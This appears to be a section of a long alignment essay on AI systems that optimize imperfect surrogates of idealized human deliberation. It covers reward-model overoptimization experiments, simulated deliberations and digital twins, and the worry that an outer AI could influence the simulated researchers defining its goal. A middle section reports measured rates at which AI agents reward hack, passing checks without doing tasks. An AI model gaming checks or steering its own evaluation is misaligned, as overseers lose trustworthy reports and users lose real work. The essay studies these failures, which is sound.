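These proofs show that catastrophic functions exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the function with the spike is not particularly natural, and that estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which functions a training process favors. The proofs do show that a surrogate's average accuracy on a sample of cases is not enough to make it safe to optimize.

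### Experiments on learned models of human judgment

Researchers have observed this type of failure in language models. In an influential early experiment in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The researchers used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. In some runs they generated up to 60,000 responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest, and in others they used reinforcement learning.

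The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the distance between the optimized system and the original one (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). When the researchers kept the best of many responses, the gain in the gold score was close to

R(*d*) = *d* · (α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back to zero. The researchers settled on this formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

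Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had another distribution or other Goodhart effects were involved. Their experiment is limited because the "true" score was itself the output of a model. It measured how well small neural networks imitate a larger one, and people might have disagreed with the gold model about the most heavily optimized responses.

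*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which of a proxy's scoring errors do the most harm. A common form of training makes a response more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At one plausible setting, with scores from 0 to 1, the factor for a response that scores 1 is about 150 times the factor for one that scores 0.5. The optimized system then rarely produces responses the proxy scores low, so errors in those scores hardly matter, and most of the harm comes from errors in the highest scores.

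In one theoretical model, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly soon leads to nearly optimal results. A proxy that reverses the order of the top responses looks acceptable at first but fails as optimization continues. If it reverses the top half, a fully optimized system produces responses only as good as the original system's median response.

Zhang and colleagues used checklists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model, GPT-4.1, wrote for each prompt. GPT-4.1 also judged which response was really better. On pairs of weaker responses, the initial checklists matched its judgments 66.2% of the time. On pairs of stronger responses, where accuracy mattered most, they matched only 40.3% of the time, partly because ties counted as errors. When GPT-4.1 refined the checklists by comparing four pairs of excellent responses, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2%.

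Refining the checklists also improved training. On medical questions, a system trained with the initial checklists beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for one trained with checklists refined on excellent and varied responses. In longer runs, systems trained with the initial checklists peaked early and quickly got worse. Better checklists delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

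An AI that models an idealized deliberation faces a harder version of the same problem. The actions it rates highest will often be unusual, and it has the least evidence about how the deliberators would judge unusual actions. Zhang and colleagues could get excellent responses from stronger language models and have a judge compare them, but nobody can supply examples of the deliberators' verdicts on excellent plans.

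### Why counting errors is not enough

Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied training that gradually shifts probability toward highly rewarded responses. In one simulation, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre response is initially much more likely than the best one, training concentrates on it and can get stuck there for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training shifts probability directly to the best one instead.

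Other errors have little effect on training because they are wrong scores for responses that the original system almost never produces. However, the protection that Shang and colleagues prove weakens exponentially as training goes on. The spike in the model of Cross and colleagues might therefore remain harmless for a long time under this kind of training, but a powerful planner that searched directly for the highest score would find it.

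Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models, again treating another reward model as the truth. They compared the true improvement with several measures of the reward model's accuracy, including new ones that ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The new measures usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. A designer who picks the most accurate surrogate therefore might not get the one that is safest to optimize.

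How far a system has moved from its starting point is also an unreliable guide. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate a system's behavior on a nearby error, while a large change may lead to behavior that is still scored accurately. In Wahi's earlier work, revising a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the system to use vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

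### How much selection the evidence can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given amount of evidence can support. Their theoretical model has responses with independent, normally distributed values. A system learns about these values only from *M* comparisons between pairs, and may move only a limited distance *K* from its starting behavior, measured by the KL divergence. If σ is the standard deviation of the values and all the responses are relevant to the question, the improvement is at most

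σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*M*)}).

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 37%. Doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, stronger optimization cannot raise the ceiling, and with an imperfect proxy it may do harm.

They tested the prediction with proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, again using a model as the gold standard, this time one with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, a proxy chose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The square root of the logarithm of *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score that the smallest proxies achieved, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. These results support steeply diminishing returns more clearly than they support the exact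 formula.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

Reward models for chat responses are a fairly narrow test. AI systems now carry out long tasks as agents, and several organizations measure how often they reward hack, meaning they get credit for a task without really doing it. The security startup Gray Swan publishes such results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

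In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says a model can learn to cheat in training if it is rewarded for passing a check and finds a way to pass without doing the work. Gray Swan also warns that low rates of cheating add up, since agents get many opportunities to cheat every day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

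The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the models compared, but at 11% it was nearly three times the model's rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. The researcher Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the behavior. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some actions that break the rules or go beyond the scope of a task.

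These figures show that optimization against a check can produce agents that satisfy the check and neglect the task. They are weaker evidence that an AI would misjudge an idealized deliberation, because an agent that breaks an explicit rule may understand what its users want. If so, it is more like an AI whose goal has been replaced than one that has made an honest error about U. The low rates do not settle much about surrogates either. Developers can train against copied answers and faked results because testers can recognize them, but no tester can recognize when an agent is exploiting an error about what people would conclude after a thousand years.

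### What changes if the AI discounts and revises

The reward models in these experiments give each response a fixed score that doesn't indicate how confident the model is. The optimizer maximizes that score as if it were correct and has no incentive to check it. The experiments are therefore most informative about an AI trained on the predicted verdict or a best-guess maximizer, and less so about an expected-value maximizer, which also takes its uncertainty into account. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it is often better to train a system to form accurate beliefs and apply preferences afterwards, because building preferences into the training can erase distinctions that later decisions need. A reward model erases such a distinction when it gives 0.7 both to a plan it can evaluate reliably and to one it is guessing about.

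The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed need not happen to an expected-value maximizer. If its probabilities are sound, its expected score for an action already allows for errors in its estimates, so a wider search does not make the expected result worse. It can also use more computation to recheck the leading candidates. In the first example of this section, a fresh simulation of the best of a million plans would give an estimate of 0 on average instead of 4.9, and the AI would see that the plan had only been lucky. Rechecking doesn't help with the sedative, because a second simulation of the same kind repeats the mistake.

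The beneficial errors also largely disappear. They help a training process that might otherwise get stuck on a mediocre response. An AI that compares its options directly does not get stuck that way, so it gains nothing from underrating one of them.

The finding that errors about the best-rated options matter most still applies, because an expected-value maximizer also acts on whichever option it ranks first. A mistake about an option it would never choose does no harm. The maximizer gains a reason to look harder at the options near the top.

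The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derive applies to any way of using the comparisons, including a perfect Bayesian one. Their model assumes that nothing is known about a response until someone compares it with another. Under that assumption, the largest possible improvement for an AI is zero, because it has no comparisons from the deliberators (*M* = 0). An AI that has learned about people from other sources is in a better position. How much better depends on how well that knowledge applies to the deliberators, and more optimization cannot make up for knowledge that doesn't apply to them.

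Averaging protects against a thin spike. Suppose the railway AI assigns 95% probability to the correct value function and 5% to the catastrophic one. The collision then has an expected value of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for letting both trains go straight on. The AI would cause the collision only if it assigned the catastrophic function a probability above 90%. The theorem of Cross and colleagues still covers this AI, because an average over hypotheses is also a value function and could have a spike. But that would require an error shared by most of the AI's hypotheses, or an error in a hypothesis that it holds with great confidence.

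The AI can also be wrong about how large its errors are. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, as the AI believes, but its errors have a standard deviation of 3 when it thinks they have a standard deviation of 1. It then halves its estimates when it should divide them by ten. After comparing a million plans, it expects about 7.7 from the best one and gets about 1.5. It would choose that plan over one it knew for certain to be worth 5. The AI might notice that its estimates are more spread out than it expected, but it could not tell from the spread alone whether the errors or the true scores varied more than it had assumed.

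Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can capture the problems with proposals that an optimizer has selected for scoring well under that prior. They argue that nobody would trust a person's judgment under such conditions, and that the problem would remain even if an AI's judgments about values matched a person's perfectly. Averaging over its hypotheses does not help the river AI if contentment counts as a sign of approval under all of them. A stronger search then makes the AI more likely to find the sedative.

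## What the AI's priors supply where the deliberation cannot be computed

The river AI has to score the dam, but it has records only of reversible projects. Its score depends on its prior where those records provide no evidence.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a model M after the AI sees data D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that M gave to the data:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · P(D | M).

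If two models predict the data equally well, the data don't change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the river AI considers only two models, one with no penalty for irreversible projects and one with a penalty of 0.5, and its prior makes the model without the penalty four times as likely. The dam's expected score is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, the same as the canal's. An AI that favors the simpler model by more than four to one will build the dam, and one that favors it by less will build the canal, however many reversible projects they have studied. Under a standard simplicity prior, which halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its program, a four-to-one ratio corresponds to a difference of two bits, and a rule about irreversible harm would surely take more than two bits to write.

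A neural network does not keep a list of models with explicit probabilities. Its inductive bias comes from its design, its training method and whatever else it has learned. If it has read a great deal by people who regret losing valleys, it may expect a penalty that the town's records never mention. (A prior can also give weight to malign hypotheses, such as the planted files that Nardo worried about.)

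### One set of choices, opposite values

Observing people more closely does not remove the ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers an AI that already knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to infer what the person values. The paper models the person as a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behavior and includes all their biases and mistakes. The AI looks for a pair (*p*, R) that produces the observed behavior π, so that *p*(R) = π.

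Suppose a farmer in the valley turns down every offer for her land. At least three pairs fit.

| What the farmer values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the land | Takes the option she values most | Refuses to sell |
| Getting rid of the land | Takes the option she values least | Refuses to sell |
| Nothing | Refuses out of habit, whatever she values | Refuses to sell |

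The same trick works for any person. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner −*p* that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R). Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π.

The reversed planner with the reversed values predicts every choice the person makes.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that simplicity does not separate the perverse farmer from the ordinary one, although people would reject the perverse one because the ordinary one seems simpler. If complexity means the length of the shortest program, the reversed pair is longer by only the few bits needed to write two minus signs. Simplicity may even favor a false account over the true one. An accurate account of a person has to include how strongly each bias affects them, for example why an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account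 on which the person simply values doing whatever they do can leave all this out, and its complexity is close to the lowest possible. The arguments that the true account is more complex are informal. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest.

An AI may still face this problem with an idealized deliberation, even though it seems to need only to predict what people write. If it cannot run the deliberation, it may have to predict the verdict from what people value and which of their habits are mistakes, because reflection should remove mistakes and leave values in place. The accounts of the farmer agree about what she does today, but if she chose well, she would keep the land on the ordinary account and sell it on the perverse one.

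A more realistic disagreement has the same form. The farmer may refuse to sell because she loves the valley, or because people tend to dislike losing what they already have. If the AI attributes her refusal to love, it will predict that the deliberators would protect the valley, but if it attributes the refusal to loss aversion, it will predict that they would overcome that aversion.

People make such judgments about each other all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behavior alone. An AI that predicts the deliberation by separating values from mistakes needs such assumptions too.

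### From days of reflection to centuries

Even a perfect record of how people reflect would cover only hours, years or at most a lifetime. Suppose researchers find that 60% of people support a proposed dam after a day of thought, 58% after ten days and 56% after a hundred. One model has support falling by 2 percentage points whenever the time increases tenfold, which leaves about 49% in favor after a thousand years. Another assumes people have finished changing their minds after a hundred days, so support stays at 56%. Both models fit all three measurements, but only the second predicts majority support after a thousand years.

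QACI also requires this extrapolation, even though each of its rounds lasts only a day and the AI could study how the user spends ordinary days. In a late round, the user opens a file of notes from thousands of earlier days, and nobody has ever observed a person reading such a file.

History provides some evidence about longer periods, since people have argued about slavery and other moral questions for centuries. But each generation passed its arguments on to people who lived with different laws, technologies and rulers. An AI using history as a guide would have to decide which changes in moral views came from better arguments and which from changed circumstances, and it would again need assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

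### Modelling choices that settle moral questions

Anyone who simulates a person has to decide what to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests either leaving hunger out of the brain model or letting the simulated person get hungry but make no decisions until after eating. Its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so even the model's posture and surroundings could affect the outcome. The designers would also have to decide how long to run the simulation and whether to include occasional events that test the person under stress. The post objects that nobody has strong intuitions about how long to run a simulated philosopher, whereas people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

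These choices are part of the definition, so they change U itself, but at least someone makes them deliberately. An AI makes similar choices when it builds a surrogate, and it may make them to save computation. Suppose the definition gives the deliberators bodies, but the AI leaves out thirst because simulating it takes a lot of computation and hardly affects its predictions about past projects. The town then proposes a plan that supplies more water on average but leaves one household in a hundred without water for a week every summer. Deliberators who know thirst might score the plan at 0.3 and the simplified ones at 0.7, so the AI would have settled a moral question by choosing to save computation.

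Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which mediates between people who disagree about politics, is a working system that contains such choices. One language model writes statements that a group might accept, and another predicts how much each member would agree with them. The members write their opinions, rank the statements and respond to the winning one in private. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that this design overemphasizes agreement and reduces people's part in the deliberation to producing and rating opinions. Someone who thought a good discussion should sometimes sharpen a disagreement would have built a different machine. But the members rank the statements themselves, so they can overrule the machine's predictions about them, which the idealized deliberators could not do.

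### Biases in models that predict human judgment

Models that predict human preferences can learn a strong bias from a weak pattern in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, more like a list, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair of responses. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On average, an increase in a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

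The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of the data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. They may have liked it for other reasons, such as its accuracy, but a learner trained only on their choices cannot distinguish those reasons from a preference for jargon. The river AI could make the same mistake with report length if the best projects in its records happened to have the longest reports.

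Models' probabilities can also depend on how someone words the question. For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models to estimate the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately the probability of the opposite outcome. The two answers should add up to 100. Each model's score is the average amount by which they exceed it:

score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100.

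Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, and two of Anthropic's models had negative ones, −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism. But the formula would also give a positive score to a model that overestimated the chance of whatever the question mentioned, so the results are clearer evidence of inconsistency than of optimism. An AI with this fault might put the chance that the deliberators would approve of the dam at 60% and the chance that they would not at 50%. Its decision could then depend on which of the two questions it asked itself.

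The inconsistency disappeared when a scenario stated the relevant statistic, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, but nobody can give an AI a comparable statistic for the verdicts of idealized deliberations. A warning about the bias moved one model's estimates by 3.6 points, about a third of its score of 10. Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant, lowered the scores in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models, so an AI's estimate of the verdict might depend partly on which company trained it.

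An AI could approximate the deliberation by thinking longer if that made its judgment more like that of people who had reflected. Kraishan (2026) tested a related prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, that more thinking should weaken cognitive biases. The study gave seven models from four families 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant change, such as a number that might influence an estimate. The models answered in 12,350 calls, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words).

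Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that did not reason, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, affected the models as it affects people. Four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction from people's in all seven models, although the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. Irrelevant details still changed the models' answers, so the models had not simply become free of human bias. An instruction to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it, but with so few items the result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057).

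The study provides little evidence about very long reflection. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average even when it could use 8,192, and no model averaged much more than 1,600, though current systems can work on a problem for far longer. Still, a larger reasoning budget did not by itself reproduce what careful reflection is supposed to do for people.

### Digital twins and the people they copy

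Some researchers have built "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy (1 is a perfect match) | Correlation with the person's answers |
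|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

About seven-eighths of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general picture of people, and the rest came from all the information about the individual. The digital twins' answers also varied less than people's, relied on stereotypes and were often too rational. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, a smaller 2025 study of trust in health care, found that twins' answers clustered near the middle of the scale and showed much less distrust than real patients and citizens reported.

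Excessive rationality might do less harm in a model of idealized people, who should reason better than people do today. The loss of variety is more worrying, because a simulated society of typical fourth-century people would have left out Gregory of Nyssa.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports better results for twins that answered surveys for online workers. The system used a twin's answer only if its confidence was above 75%, which happened for 51.1% of questions, and asked the worker the rest. An AI unsure about the deliberators would have nobody to ask.

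### Simulated deliberations compared with real ones

A deliberative poll gives a representative group of people balanced information and time to discuss an issue, and surveys them before and after. In 2017, South Korea held one about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues repeated it with language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six for three rounds. The table compares the real panel with the two models whose agents changed most during the debate. It shows the share in favor of finishing the reactors among those who took a side.

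| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

In all six models' simulations, the deliberation ended with a majority against finishing the reactors, the opposite of the real result. All six models could name the real outcome when asked directly, so they did not lack the information. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators, and this may explain part of the difference.

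Exchanging arguments seems to have made little difference to where most groups ended up, though an observer who read only the transcripts could easily have concluded that the agents were persuading each other. In separate experiments on other policy questions, the agents answered each other's points and gave reasons for both sides. But when Jang and colleagues kept the agents from seeing one another's contributions, the groups ended in nearly the same place in five of the six models. In the reactor debate, agents who talked only to themselves finished within 9 points of those who had debated. Between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides when they read an opposing argument labeled as their own earlier statement, but far fewer did when the same argument came from another participant.

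The agents' answers also varied less than real people's. When two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose their top two options on a survey question, they picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. Two agents with matching descriptions did so 46% to 47% of the time.

Simulated groups may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared human and simulated groups discussing a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated agent started with a real participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in a model's ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

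Most of the reasoning groups agreed on the right answer to the original puzzle. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not rely on a memorized solution. The reasoning groups still reached full agreement 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement was no sign that a group was right.

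For *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues built twins of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The twins changed their ratings more than the people did. In 11 of 12 models, they also moved more consistently toward the ratings they saw, a statistically significant difference in eight. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents discount what others say, but the Korean agents had to respond to arguments, while the twins saw ratings. In both studies, a model that predicted people's initial opinions would still have mispredicted how those opinions changed.

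The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of participants. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families drift toward a characteristic opinion, which can lie outside the range of the agents' initial views. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) likewise questions the assumption that the prompt controls an agent's behavior and that researchers can therefore swap one model for another. If the river AI used such agents to simulate the deliberators, it might mistake its own leaning for what the deliberators would conclude on reflection.

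### Whether people would converge anyway

These errors would matter less if almost every group of thoughtful people eventually reached the same verdict, because the AI could then start with a poor picture of the deliberators and still reach the right verdict. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the right utility function in this scenario to a bright beacon on a high hill, which travelers would notice from any lower hill where they had stopped. The post considers such convergence possible, but not certain enough to bet the future on.

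Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss a similar hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a dictator might produce a mostly great future. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill also considers partial convergence, after which groups with different moral views would compromise and trade. The verdict would then depend on how much influence each group had, so a surrogate that left out the smaller groups would get the compromise wrong.

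Real deliberations offer some evidence that opinions converge. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that deliberative polls often change average opinion and can bring people closer together on complicated policy questions, though less so on issues tied to identity. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large polls, found that deliberation can lead to consensus or polarization, depending on the issue, the arguments and the opinions people start with. Deliberative polls last only days, so they are weak evidence about what would happen over centuries.

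Convergence among people would help the AI only if its model of them converged on the same verdict. The simulated debates on Korean policy questions show how a model can converge on a different one. On six of seven questions, groups ended up close together whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each. But on five of the seven, the actual population's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final positions. An AI that ran its simulation from many starting points and always got the same answer could mistake its own model's tendency toward that answer for proof that the deliberators would converge.

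### What more capable AI would learn

A capable AI might acquire good assumptions about people simply by learning about the world, as Morphism expected. In an interview with Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand human values and could explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad. An AI that has read millions of people's explanations of each other's motives would hardly take the perverse account of the farmer seriously. Writing is also behavior, so the theorem about planners and values still applies in principle. But an AI that interprets people as they interpret one another has adopted their shared assumptions, which are a sensible starting point for predicting what they would conclude. These assumptions are less helpful where reflection would overturn them, as it eventually overturned assumptions about slavery.

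Some errors shrink as models grow. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 models trained with different amounts of computation and 35 larger ones. Predictions of survey answers and of behavior in psychology experiments mostly improved with scale, especially for populations that appear often in English text. Models' general ability explained 60% of the differences in how well they predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6% for Pakistanis' opinions. A surrogate might therefore become an excellent model of some deliberators but remain a poor model of others.

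Progress was slowest on the task most like predicting a deliberation, which was to predict Americans' survey answers in 2019 from what the same people had said in earlier decades. The best model got 65% right, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 points would take more than 1,000 times as much training computation. Even after training on the experiments, models with 8 billion parameters were no better than much smaller ones at predicting some human habits, including how people avoid risk. The models were small by current standards, so the pattern might not hold for larger ones.

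*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Newer base models, which have learned only to predict text, were better at predicting people, but post-training made almost every model worse at it. In the Qwen family, the gap between base and post-trained models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This may explain why *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (2026) found that larger and newer assistants did not consistently imitate people better than smaller ones. A more capable AI could know more about people and still predict them less accurately, because its developers had trained it to give correct and helpful answers.

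Developers can correct such biases when they have human answers to train on. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, also predicted people's behavior better in experiments it had not seen. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering response was the worse one, which reduced disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. Both corrections required a record of what people chose, which nobody has for the deliberators.

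More computation could partly make up for this, since a more detailed simulation would leave fewer gaps for the prior to fill. An AI might eventually simulate thirst instead of leaving it out. But a more accurate simulation cannot settle whether the deliberators should be able to feel thirst, because the AI has to know which people to simulate before it can start.

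## What is lost when the deliberators' tools are left out of the model

Even an AI that knew exactly which people to simulate would be unable to run the tools they built. The simulated person in Christiano's design uses an unlimited computer, and the notes passed between QACI's rounds can contain software. Given centuries, such people would write programs, train AI assistants and start simulations of their own, and before long they might leave most of the work to these tools.

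Suppose the river AI models the deliberators' first weeks of discussion in some detail. In the fifth week, they start an assistant that will compute for longer than the age of the universe, and ask it whether the town should flood the valley. The river AI cannot run the assistant, so it takes a shortcut in its surrogate and stipulates that the deliberators build a reliable assistant that tells them the answer. To continue, the river AI has to fill in that answer using only its own judgment.

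### How their conclusion becomes the AI's own

Up to a point, the AI is right to use its own judgment. Suppose it believes that the assistant knows everything it knows and reasons at least as well. Let X be an uncertain quantity, such as the number of years the dam would last, and let X̂ be the assistant's eventual estimate. Then the AI should expect

E[X̂] = E[X].

If the AI expected the assistant's estimate to be higher than its own, it should already have raised its own. (A logical inductor learns to defer to its future beliefs in roughly this way.) The AI's best guess at a stronger reasoner's answer is therefore its own answer, so it ends up substituting its own conclusion for the deliberators' without making an error in reasoning.

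But the equation covers only the average of the answers the assistant might give. Suppose the AI sees a 70% chance that the assistant would show the flooding to be nearly harmless, so that the deliberators would score the dam at 0.8, and a 30% chance that it would reveal a grave harm, so that they would score it at 0.3. The dam's expected score is 0.65, against 0.7 for the canal. If the AI could learn the assistant's answer first, it would choose the better project in each case and average 0.77, so it has a reason to wait, since choosing the canal now would score 0.07 less.

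An AI that writes only its best guess into its model loses this reason. It might record that the deliberators would end up 70% sure, which attributes its own uncertainty to people who would have resolved it. It would then see no reason to wait and would build the canal. Or it might record the likelier answer as a fact and build the dam.

Christiano argues on Arbital that the deliberators need only be as wise as the AI. If reasons the AI cannot anticipate do not affect its choice, then until it can predict something about what the unlimited computer would produce, a definition without the computer would lead to the same best guess about how to act. Christiano notes that people would demand far more of a process they trusted with the entire future than of one that only has to judge today's actions. The computer does give the AI a stronger reason to wait, since people with better tools could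 end up further from present opinion, but only if the AI keeps track of the different answers they might reach.

A 2012 reply on LessWrong, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objected that Christiano's proposal amounted to outsourcing the extrapolation of values to a group of uploads (simulated human minds). The uploads can in turn outsource it to their assistants. Since the AI can consult neither the uploads nor the assistants, it has to do the extrapolation itself, even though it was supposed to get its values from them.

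An AI that fills the gap in this way may still be pursuing U. But if it starts using its own answer to test whether an assistant is reliable, it becomes like the AI that blamed a programming error when a simulation's result didn't match its model.

### Whether the deliberators build their tools safely

"They build a reliable assistant and it tells them the answer" assumes several things, including that the assistant is reliable. The simulated people could run a very capable AI without understanding its goals, which is what AI developers fear doing in the real world. That AI could not directly hurt anyone outside the simulation, but it might end up writing the deliberators' verdict.

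Participants in the 2012 LessWrong discussion of the proposal considered a special case in which the simulated researchers run the outer AI, whose goal is their verdict. One participant, apparently Vladimir Nesov, called it a kind of reverse AI box problem, because the researchers have to keep the outer AI from getting in, at least at first, rather than keep a boxed AI from getting out. Nesov thought they would need the same precaution against any other unsafe AI, so the case added no new problem.

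Another participant, apparently Wei Dai, asked how the researchers could keep the outer AI out if the number they output depended on what it did. To calculate the number, their program would have to include a description of the AI, explicitly or otherwise. Nesov answered that the AI is supposed to control the number but not the researchers who decide how to define it. Wei Dai suggested that this separation was only a safety heuristic, which the researchers might modify or drop as they became more powerful. Once they understood enough theory to do so safely, they might partly simulate the outer AI, or reason about what it would do under various definitions of its goal. Nesov accepted the point.

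The outer AI therefore has to predict when the researchers would decide that they understood enough, and whether they would be right. Both predictions depend on a theory that nobody has yet. The AI may also be predicting people who are predicting it. For example, the river AI might expect the deliberators to simulate it, judge that it reasons well, and give a high score to whichever project it picks. It could then choose either the dam or the canal and expect to be right. This is an error only if the deliberators would not actually defer to it, but in that case the one false belief keeps their real verdict from constraining the AI's answer to any question.

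A commenter on the 2013 post *an argument against indirect normativity* was optimistic about the simulated researchers because they could notice any problem that people can notice now. They could also put off dangerous activities, such as bargaining with other powerful agents, while they had only "poorly-understood tools". The outer AI can therefore predict with some confidence that sensible people would avoid the well-known hazards. It can be less confident about hazards that nobody has noticed yet, and centuries of work with unlimited computing power would probably turn up many. The commenter was more worried about the outer AI, which might lose a bargaining game because of a flaw in how it makes decisions and, in effect, stop evaluating its goal.

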